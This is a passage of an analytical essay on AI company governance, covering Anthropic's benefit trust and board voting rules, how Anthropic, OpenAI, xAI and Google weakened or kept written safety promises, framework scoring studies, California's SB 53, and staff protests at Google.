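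The independent trust's power to elect most of the board also lets Anthropic have a less independent nominating committee. Because of that power, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" on the Nasdaq and can skip some of the usual requirements, including the one for an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

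The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston asked whether Anthropic had kept its promise of a majority, and answered "Kinda." He thought it was unclear which directors counted as the trust's choices. By his count, the departure of the software executive Jay Kreps (not the economist discussed earlier) left the board in May with three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The trust still had the right to fill the vacancy, but it had no majority in the meantime.

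### The vote to replace the chief executive

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that during the OpenAI crisis, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. Investors wanted to hear this, but it should worry anyone who hopes the trust could remove a reckless chief executive.

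The trust can't fire Amodei directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can only elect and remove directors, who can dismiss him. The trustees would first have to agree among themselves, which takes three of the intended five if they decide by majority. They might then have to replace any of their directors who disagreed with them before the directors voted.

Suppose the three directors the trust chooses on its own vote to dismiss Amodei, and the three the founders elect, including Amodei, vote against. If a majority of the directors present is enough, as is usual in Delaware, the outcome depends on the director whose appointment needs the committee's consent.

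| The consent seat | Everyone votes | Amodei steps aside from the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Its holder sides with the trust | 4–3, dismissed | 4–2, dismissed |
| Nobody holds it | 3–3, stays | 3–2, dismissed |
| Its holder sides with the founders | 3–4, stays | 3–3, stays |

The trust can therefore win only if the director in the consent seat votes against the founders, one of the founders' own directors changes sides, or Amodei stays out of a vote while the consent seat is empty. Amodei is unlikely to stay out of a vote if he expects to lose his job.

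A surprise dismissal would also be harder than at OpenAI, where a majority of the directors could act by written consent. Under Delaware's default rule for an ordinary company, directors can act without a meeting only if all of them sign. The trust's directors would therefore have to call a meeting that Amodei could attend, and he would have time to talk to staff and investors before it started. This would spare Anthropic some of the chaos of November 2023, but it would also make a dismissal much less likely to succeed.

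### The vote to end the trust

If the founders lost a board vote, they couldn't use their 50.1% to remove the trust's directors, because only the trust can do that. But according to thezvi, the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees.

Any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share. To overrule the trust, they would also need enough votes from employees holding Class E stock, which only gives them a say on special matters. thezvi explains that an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares the employee has pledged to charity. So the simplest way to overrule the trust appears to be for four founders to join with the employees who have pledged the most shares. Public investors can't overrule it by themselves, and their votes aren't needed.

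Outside shareholders together have less than half of the general votes, so they can't outvote the founders on anything decided that way. This contradicts the headline Gioino's article carried before the listing, which said Wall Street could veto Anthropic's safety mission. Even a supermajority rule for general votes would leave the founders in the strongest position. If ending the trust took 75% of those votes, the founders would start with 50.1% and need about half of the Class A votes. At 85%, they would need about 70%. No coalition of shareholders could reach either threshold without the founders.

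Anthropic therefore seems to have kept the override through the listing but changed who can use it. In 2023 the risk was that a large majority of investors might strip the trust of its powers. Now the founders hold the override, but they need the employees' agreement to use it. The founders, who have the most power over this decision, also seem to have the most to gain from it. If the two groups ended the trust while the Class F share still existed, the founders would presumably elect the whole board, because their 50.1% already decides every seat that the trust doesn't.

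Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on special matters, which is a less drastic option than the mass resignation that OpenAI's staff threatened. If the staff agreed with the trust, their vote could make it hard for the founders to remove the trust. The vote could also make it easier for staff to revolt against the trust, since nobody would have to resign.

### Should anyone be able to overrule a guardian?

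Jesse Fried, the critic of self-appointed guardians, sees a case for the override because it keeps them within bounds. Trustees who choose their own successors ordinarily answer to nobody else, and over ten or twenty years they might become careless or develop a private agenda. They might also make an honest mistake, as the OpenAI directors arguably did in 2023. If a very large majority can correct such mistakes, the trustees have a reason to explain themselves and keep allies. The override may also make investors and founders willing to grant the trust real powers in the first place, since few founders would permanently hand their company to five people they had never worked with.

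Critics reply that the override removes the protection just when the public needs it. Nobody will bother to overrule a trust that picks uncontroversial directors. Trustees will face pressure when they block something worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the more it is worth, the easier it will be to assemble a large majority against them. Trustees who expect to lose such a confrontation may avoid it. The override would then have constrained them without being used, which outsiders would find very hard to detect.

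Both arguments are sound but incomplete, so the answer depends on who can override the trust. A vote that needs broad agreement among people with different interests is a reasonable check on rogue trustees, because such people would seldom unite against a trust that was doing its job well. The version in the prospectus gives much of the power to a less diverse group, seven colleagues who left OpenAI together and have worked closely ever since.

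The founders also each held a stake worth about $27 billion at the opening price. If a delay cut the company's value by 5%, each would lose roughly $1.4 billion on paper. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which brings the personal loss below $300 million each, although they might still care about the value of their gifts. The trustees, who would lose nothing, can propose a change of leadership, but the founders can apparently overrule them with the employees' help.

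Defenders of the arrangement can argue that the founders have shown more interest in safety than most shareholders would, and that the company is safer in their hands than exposed to the market. That may be true, but it would mean that the founders' beliefs are protecting the mission and the trust is mostly a backup for later. The fourth condition for enforcement in the earlier example, that the guardians' decision holds, depends on the same people who would be breaking the promise.

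An override with more safeguards would meet Fried's concern while weakening the trust less. Anthropic could add more independent voters by requiring a majority of public shareholders to agree with the founders and employees, or it could impose a one-year waiting period before the trust lost any power. Public shareholders might well vote for profit, so the waiting period is probably the better safeguard. It would give the trustees time to state their case publicly and regulators time to react.

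### When the founders leave

The trust should grow stronger as the founders depart. At first, though, departures reduce the number of founders needed to control the Class F share, because each remaining founder has one vote. If two leave, three of the remaining five can direct it. Once most of the founders have gone, the share lapses, and the employees' Class E votes expire with it.

The Standard reports that the board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders elect about a third of it each year. This is an old defence against hostile takeovers. On a board of seven, a buyer who won every contested seat at one annual meeting would have two or three directors and need a second meeting to get a majority. While the trust has the power to elect most of the directors, such a buyer could never win more than three seats, so the staggered terms add little protection.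 They matter much more if the trust has lost that power by then.

Staggering could also weaken the trust. In Delaware, stockholders can normally remove directors on a staggered board only for a specific cause, such as misconduct, unless the certificate says otherwise. The trust would lose its main means of influence if Anthropic's certificate doesn't preserve its right to remove its directors freely, and a director who no longer cared about the mission could stay for up to three years.

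thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic after this point, but doesn't find that very reassuring. He thinks the founders' share will last until well after the date by which Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. The trust would then become independent of the founders only after the most important decisions.

Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share going away or passing to someone who isn't bound by the mission. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That duty is as weak as at any public benefit corporation, but the listing has made it easier to start a lawsuit. If Anthropic were unlisted, stockholders would need 2% of the shares to sue, or $40 billion worth at a $2 trillion valuation. Because it is listed, they need only $2 million worth, about 18,000 shares at the opening price. A charity or a small group of worried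 investors could afford that, but they would still have to persuade a judge that the directors had ignored the mission altogether.

### What the trust has done so far

The trust's best-documented activity is choosing directors. It appointed Jay Kreps in 2024, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in May 2025 and Narasimhan in 2026. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) quotes the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, praising Hastings's leadership experience and philanthropy. Daniela Amodei called Hastings "an ideal addition".

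These are experienced directors, and some have useful knowledge. Narasimhan runs a company in an industry where regulators decide whether a product is safe enough to sell, and he serves on the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But none of the three is known for work on AI safety. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and the appointments support his view. If the trust wanted to test management's safety claims, it would probably have put at least one technical specialist on the board by now.

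The same is true of the trustees. Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In July 2026 it added Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve (Asianet Newsable, *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*), and in October the physicist Christopher Stubbs (CNA, *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*). They joined Shah, who works in global health, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine, bringing the number of trustees to four. Bernanke has run an independent institution under political pressure, and that experience may prove more useful than technical knowledge. But no trustee has come from AI safety research since Christiano left.

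The trust's membership has also been unstable. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026, when two of the founding trustees finished their terms. In August he left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, which reduced the trust to three people just as the company was planning new powers for its founders. If the trustees vote by majority, two people could then have decided who filled the trust's board seats. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar behaved improperly. But a trustee who might one day want a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and the ban on owning shares doesn't remove that incentive. A rule that trustees can't work for Anthropic for several years after leaving would weaken it and be easy to adopt.

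Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about online content. They think an effective oversight body needs binding decisions, secure funding, control over its own membership, standards that the company can't easily change, and published reasons. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call Anthropic's trust "genuinely innovative" but think the company can do more. By these criteria, the trust does well on membership and its elections bind the company, but it does badly on published reasons. Anthropic doesn't have to answer the trustees' advice in public, and it wrote the safety policy that the trustees might use to judge a release. Yoshino and Lemos have reason to promote their own institution as a model, but the gaps they point to are real.

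The public record of the trust includes appointments and expressions of support, but no case in which it opposed management. This is weak evidence that the trust is passive, because most of its advice is private. It may have pressed hard over the 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy or the dispute with the US Department of Defense without outsiders knowing, or the trustees may have agreed with everything. Whether the trust would hold Anthropic to a promise that is hard to keep remains untested, since the company's leaders welcomed the directors it chose.

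Anthropic could help a great deal by publishing any case in which the trustees rejected a candidate whom management preferred, declined to renew a director, or put written objections to the board. It could do this without revealing anything commercially sensitive. It could also publish the full terms on which the committee may refuse a director for the consent seat, since those terms will decide who wins the first time the trust wants someone on the board whom the founders don't.

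## Which written safety policies lasted, and did company structure predict it?

None of the best-known written promises has survived unchanged. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, and OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research lapsed within a year, and xAI removed the limits it had drafted for its own models. The two companies with mission guardians wrote stronger policies than the rest and explained their changes better, but there is no public sign that either guardian tried to stop a change.

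### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind from any company. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put its 2023 models at level 2, meaning that they showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required security measures for storing a model and safeguards for releasing it. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling" or delay a release if its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to meet these requirements. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for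 the British government, the company called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

Anthropic also wrote, in a footnote, that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. It allowed one narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency" in which a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, traces how this exception grew. By the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

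Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page listing each revision:

- In October 2024 it doubled the interval between full evaluations from three months to six and replaced some specific testing rules with general ones. It also admitted to small lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before training models at the current one.
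- On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the list of insiders whom its level 3 security had to stop.
- On 24 February 2026 it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains the pledge to pause.

The timing of the two 2025 changes looks bad, because Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards for the first time later that May. In explaining the changes, the company argued that the level 3 misuse threat came from large numbers of people getting around a released model's safeguards, so theft by an employee would add little to it. Anthropic gave outsiders an argument they could follow and dispute, which most companies don't do.

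Anthropic kept its commitment when level 3 of its policy took effect. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It also describes the cost as reasonable, so this episode shows that the company kept its promise when the cost was moderate, whereas the higher levels would have cost far more.

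One of the higher thresholds in Anthropic's old policy applied once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case", an argument that it had reduced the danger of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder. Version 3.0 of the policy came out two weeks later without the threshold. It kept only a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had already published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6 before the threshold required it to, but it dropped the requirement when its models were close to triggering it.

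### Anthropic's reasons, and what remains of the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the public depends on what all the developers do together. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one company stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do research on the most capable models. Anthropic added that its tests were too ambiguous to prove that a threshold had been crossed, that the American government had shifted its attention to competitiveness, and that one company could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. It cited a report by the RAND research institute, which had judged the strictest of its standards for protecting models from theft "currently not possible".

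Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels so loosely that any model would pass. It said this would undermine the spirit of the policy, and it deserves some credit for not doing it. Williams and Freund defend the change on similar grounds. They were unhappy about it at first but came to think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep a commitment it won't follow. They had always thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. On that view, the rewrite only revealed how weak the promise already was.

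thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now put no value on any AI company's promises. Even Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was binding. They also point out that a pause would have been a believable warning and might have moved governments to solve the problem Anthropic cites. Publishing a report that concludes the risk is high, then releasing the model anyway, would not have the same effect.

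The dispute is over whether one company pausing alone would make the world safer, and there is no case to learn from. Any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use Anthropic's argument, and if all of them do, nobody ever pauses. Anthropic seems to have foreseen this in 2023, since it wrote the footnote about rivals' models to avoid a "race to the bottom". Firstpost reported that in 2026 the company explained the change to Business Insider by citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. A promise like this was supposed to matter under those conditions.

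Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contains two promises to delay a model that could do much of the work of AI research. Anthropic will hold back such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk and it has not. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and some of them are careless. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By version 3.4 in July, the policy also stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. That is reassuring as a statement of intent, but it does not commit the company to pausing.

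In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. Version 3.0 promised outside review of these reports only for highly capable models whose public report left out important information. Williams and Freund welcome the extra openness but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. They think the company could have promised more, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for those goals.

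### Who had to approve the rewrite

From the beginning, Anthropic's board has had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic kept this rule in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The trustees must be consulted but cannot veto a change. Their advice in February 2026 is not public.

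The trust also didn't yet control the board, since its appointees became a majority only seven weeks after the rewrite. The company had to consult the trust, but the decision doesn't show how a trust with a majority would have acted. Two weeks after the trust gained its majority, version 3.2 gave the trustees the right to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. The stronger trust may have been starting to bargain for more power, but Anthropic hasn't said so, and the trustees may have asked for these rights much earlier.

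Later revisions also reduced the access to risk reports that Anthropic promised its staff. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to share final, unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. In version 3.4, it promised the unredacted text only to "a large number" of employees, at least 200, and a lightly redacted version to the others. The change matters a little, even if the company had good security reasons for it, because employees who can compare the full report with the public one are among the few people able to notice a misleading omission.

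### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after the board crisis. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, after taking safeguards into account. It would release only models rated medium or below, and continue developing only those rated high or below.

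In April 2025 OpenAI simplified the scheme to two levels. A model with "high" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability needs them during development as well. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale, and left that risk to its ordinary usage rules.

In the most disputed addition, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are better than nothing, and outsiders can check whether OpenAI announces an adjustment. But OpenAI judges every other condition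 itself, and a safeguard can be more protective than a reckless rival's and still be poor.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency at several companies, which measure risk against what their competitors do. Meta, for example, promises to stop developing a model if safeguards fail, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Such clauses can reinforce each other. Suppose a careless developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. A second company lowers its safeguards to just above that level, and a third then lowers its own because two rivals now have weaker safeguards. Each company has followed its policy, but the public has lost most of the protection those policies were meant to provide.

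According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework also lacked detailed security measures for models with critical capability, though it had them for models with high capability. So when OpenAI designated Astra as critical under the unrevised text, outsiders could not compare the model's safeguards with a standard the company had set beforehand. The revision OpenAI has announced will show whether the company wrote the critical standard to fit the safeguards it already had in place.

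OpenAI loosened its safety policy in April 2025, while its nonprofit still had full legal control of the company, so the restructuring that October can't have caused the change. As far as anyone knows, the change also didn't require overruling the nonprofit's board.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to research how to control advanced AI. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. This was a large and unusually specific commitment, since AI researchers within a company compete for computing power.

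The promise was less specific than it seemed. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's supply was growing quickly, so that amount would have been a smaller share of the supply each year even if OpenAI had delivered all of it. OpenAI did not publish the total, a schedule or the name of anyone who would check. It could have given the team nearly everything in the fourth year and still kept the promise as written.

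Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Press reports at the time said the company broke up their team within days, although Rosie Campbell later dated the news of the breakup to the end of that year. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling for computing power. Several people familiar with the team then told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

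These accounts come from people who had lost an argument, and OpenAI's allocation records would be much better evidence. But the company could have answered them by publishing one figure for the team's share of computing power. By the tests of cost and conduct, this is the clearest failure among the four promises, since computing power was scarce, customers wanted it, and the team went without. OpenAI never published a revised promise, but it disbanded the team to which it owed the computing power.

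The nonprofit's board had the authority to demand the computing power for the team, and one of its six members led that team until the crisis in November 2023. That wasn't enough to get the team the computing power, which suggests that formal authority to enforce a promise matters less if nobody has written down what would count as breaking it.

### xAI's legal status and its late framework

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding mission. xAI merged with his social network X in 2025 and later became part of his rocket company SpaceX.

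Less than two weeks after that date, at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI joined other companies in promising to publish a frontier safety framework. It released a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for a final version, and published one in August. The final version left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's model Grok 4, released in July 2025, a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber capability.

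xAI may have deleted the thresholds because Grok 4 had crossed them or because it decided they were badly chosen, but it gave no reason that outsiders could assess. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document describing a model's tests and limitations, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. It published the card in August. The remaining framework commits xAI to very little. Under it, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are material and unjustifiable.

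xAI's change of status is better understood as a sign of how much Musk valued the public benefit label than as evidence that dropping a legal duty to the public led the company to neglect safety. xAI had no written framework while it was a public benefit corporation, so there is no earlier conduct to compare. The duty was also weak, and Musk was in control before and after the change.

### What the scoring studies measure

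Four stories are easy to choose selectively, so studies that apply the same questions to many companies are useful. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. The average score was a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

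A zero here means that the company had disclosed nothing relevant, which doesn't show that its security was poor, since companies have some reason to keep their defences quiet. The study still comes closer than most to measuring what companies do, and its top score went to the same company that failed to deliver the computing power. The White House list didn't include that pledge, so a company can do well on the promises that everyone checks while breaking one that it made alone.

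Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the text of 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They subtracted points for vague wording such as "may consider". One researcher scored each criterion first, and others checked the results for consistency.

| Company | Overall score | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
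| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores. Six other companies, including the French developer Mistral, had promised a framework at Seoul but hadn't published one. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was still a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

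Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture, which Stelling and colleagues measured by whether a company's framework described things such as leaders setting an example or staff feeling able to speak up. NVIDIA scored 75%, while xAI and Anthropic scored 50%. xAI outscored most of the 12 companies in the same year that it released Grok 4 without the promised results. Stelling and colleagues warn that, because they scored documents rather than conduct, their method may overrate a company that writes a good framework but follows it poorly.

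The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies on a wider range of evidence, including their research and model cards. Its AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI and Meta, got a D or slightly less. Meta's written framework scores one point better than Google DeepMind's, but Meta falls behind when the graders also look at what the companies do. Both methods put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, so their lead probably reflects more than well-drafted policies.

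### Did structure predict the outcome?

The table also includes Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary listed company and has no mission guardian of its own. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on its significant new models, but it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. That year it also dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

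| Company | Structure at the time | Promise | Did the text hold? | Did conduct hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust that the board had to consult | Pause if safeguards fall behind | No, withdrawn after 29 months | Yes at level 3; it never had to pause |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit control | Limits in the Preparedness Framework | In part; since April 2025 OpenAI may adjust them to rivals | Partly; it slowed work on Astra but had not updated the framework first |
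| OpenAI | Nonprofit control | 20% of its 2023 computing power for Superalignment | Never revised, but the team is gone | No, according to former staff and press reports |
| xAI | Ordinary corporation | Capability thresholds and published test results | No, the final version dropped the thresholds | No, results came late |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company | A report with each significant model | Yes | Late for Gemini 2.5 Pro |

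Company structure predicts the quality of the documents rather well. Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of 12 companies, and the two companies with mission guardians came first and second. A random ranking would produce that result 1 time in 66, so it is unlikely to be luck. But it doesn't show that the guardians caused the higher scores, because people worried enough about AI to create a guardian are also likely to write a careful policy. The third-placed company, G42 of Abu Dhabi, has no comparable guardian, but SaferAI helped to write its framework.

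With so few companies, it is harder to tell whether structure predicts conduct. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI had kept every promise and xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had broken theirs, that perfect split would occur by chance one time in ten. The actual record is messier, since OpenAI has both the highest score on the White House commitments and the clearest broken promise.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, has the same problem when comparing six arrangements for governing AI, from those covering American sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments. The arrangements covering the most capable systems looked weakest. Rost accepts that this could be because capable systems are hard to oversee or because companies designed their own commitments to be weak. Rost also accepts that six cases can suggest patterns but can't establish causes.

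Changes within a single company are more informative than differences between companies, because the founders and history stay the same. Anthropic's trust was gaining power between 2023 and 2026, while the company's policy became less binding. OpenAI weakened its framework before its restructuring. xAI made and broke its promises after its legal status had changed. None of these commitments weakened because an oversight body had just lost its powers. Changes of leadership don't explain the weakening either, since Amodei, Altman and Musk ran their companies throughout, although any of them may have changed his mind.

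The strength of the competition and the distance to the dangerous thresholds did change for all of them. Three companies with very different structures moved in the same direction within about 18 months. Rivalry is the most natural explanation, and the one Anthropic and OpenAI gave. But because rivalry affected every company, comparing them can't show how strong its effect was. The ideal control group would be an AI company without serious competitors, but none exists.

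Who can rewrite a promise, a narrower feature of company structure, does seem to matter. Anthropic's management proposed the changes to its policy, and its own board approved them. OpenAI could likewise rewrite its framework without asking anyone outside the company. By contrast, the Safety and Security Committee's veto, which OpenAI can't change without notifying the state, has lasted since 2024. This is only one case, and the committee's power may not have constrained OpenAI much yet. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had wanted to weaken the committee and been unable to.

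### A law that holds companies to their own text

Before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a company that broke its published safety policy mostly risked embarrassment. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and bars them from making materially false statements about their compliance. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

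Companies still write their own frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's approval. The law therefore penalizes a company for violating its framework but not for weakening it, so a company that deletes its promise to pause can then carry on without penalty.

This gives lawyers a new reason to prefer soft wording, since "we may consider pausing" is much harder to violate than "we will pause". Stelling and colleagues also note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. If the law has this effect, framework scores should fall over the next few years, while companies' conduct should match their documents more closely. SaferAI's researchers intend to repeat their scoring with the same method, which would show whether scores fall.

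Anthropic doesn't appear to have rewritten its policy to escape liability under California's law, although the rewrite came less than eight weeks after the law took effect. Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to meet its legal obligations. The pledge to pause was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls voluntary, so California probably couldn't have fined the company for breaking it. This is also a weakness in the law, because a company can put its most impressive promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another, and few readers will know the difference.

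A $1 million fine is too small to matter to a company worth $2 trillion. The law has more force if a violation leads to an investigation, because subpoenas and sworn answers can expose what a company would not publish voluntarily. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on more general laws, so a judge could decide it without saying what counts as violating a published framework, which would leave other companies unsure what the standard is.

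## Can staff hold a company to its promises?

Employees usually learn that a company is breaking its own safety policy well before a regulator does. They can refuse to do the work, complain inside the company or in public, or resign. Managers have reason to listen, because few people can train or test the most capable AI models and rivals are eager to hire those who can.

Several things weaken this threat. Share grants give employees a stake in fast growth, and many would lose part of a grant by leaving early. Confidentiality terms stop them from telling outsiders what they know. The company can dismiss people who complain. Resignations also remove the employees most likely to object next time, since, as the economist Albert Hirschman observed in 1970, the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave.

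But shares can also make it easier to resign on principle. An engineer who has already sold several million dollars' worth can afford to lose a salary much more easily than a new graduate can.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's staff won the clearest victory of this kind. In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. When employees found out, they told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a letter that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. About 4,000 people eventually signed, and around a dozen resigned. Nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive military work, and managers postponed it.

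In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the Maven contract. Days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people. This was less than the protesters had asked for, since Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

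Soon after the pledge, in October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also admitted that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it may not have given up much.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the new principles by citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. They didn't mention weapons or explain why Google had dropped that prohibition. The new principles replace it with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

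Still, the pledge lasted 80 months, compared with 29 for Anthropic's promise to pause. Google had no mission guardian to protect it.

### Had the norm changed, or the workforce?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, grew from about 85,000 employees in the spring of 2018 to about 183,000 at the end of 2024. Even if nobody had left, more than half the staff would have joined after the Maven protest. These newer employees had not fought for the pledge, and some had probably never heard of it.

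The norm against military work seems to have survived among a minority. In May 2024 nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. The 4,000 who signed the Maven letter were also about 5% of Google's workforce. The comparison is rough, because DeepMind's researchers may always have been warier of military work than Google's other employees. In February 2026, a year after the pledge disappeared, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Department of Defense over the military's use of Anthropic's models.

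Management's response had changed more visibly. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-in protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted its offices, though some denied taking part. The company had also laid off about 12,000 people in 2023. Anyone thinking of organising a protest in 2025 had good reason to expect a harsher reaction than in 2018.

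Giving in to staff had also become more expensive. The Maven contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, although Google's managers hoped it would grow. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were both working with defence companies, so a company that refused defence work would be leaving it to direct competitors.

A change in norms is therefore the weakest of the three explanations, because a similar share of staff made a similar demand and got a different answer. The effect of the company's growth is harder to judge. A large majority of employees signed neither letter, and their views could have changed a lot without outsiders noticing. Google could settle much of this by publishing any internal surveys that asked staff about military work.

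### Leaving OpenAI

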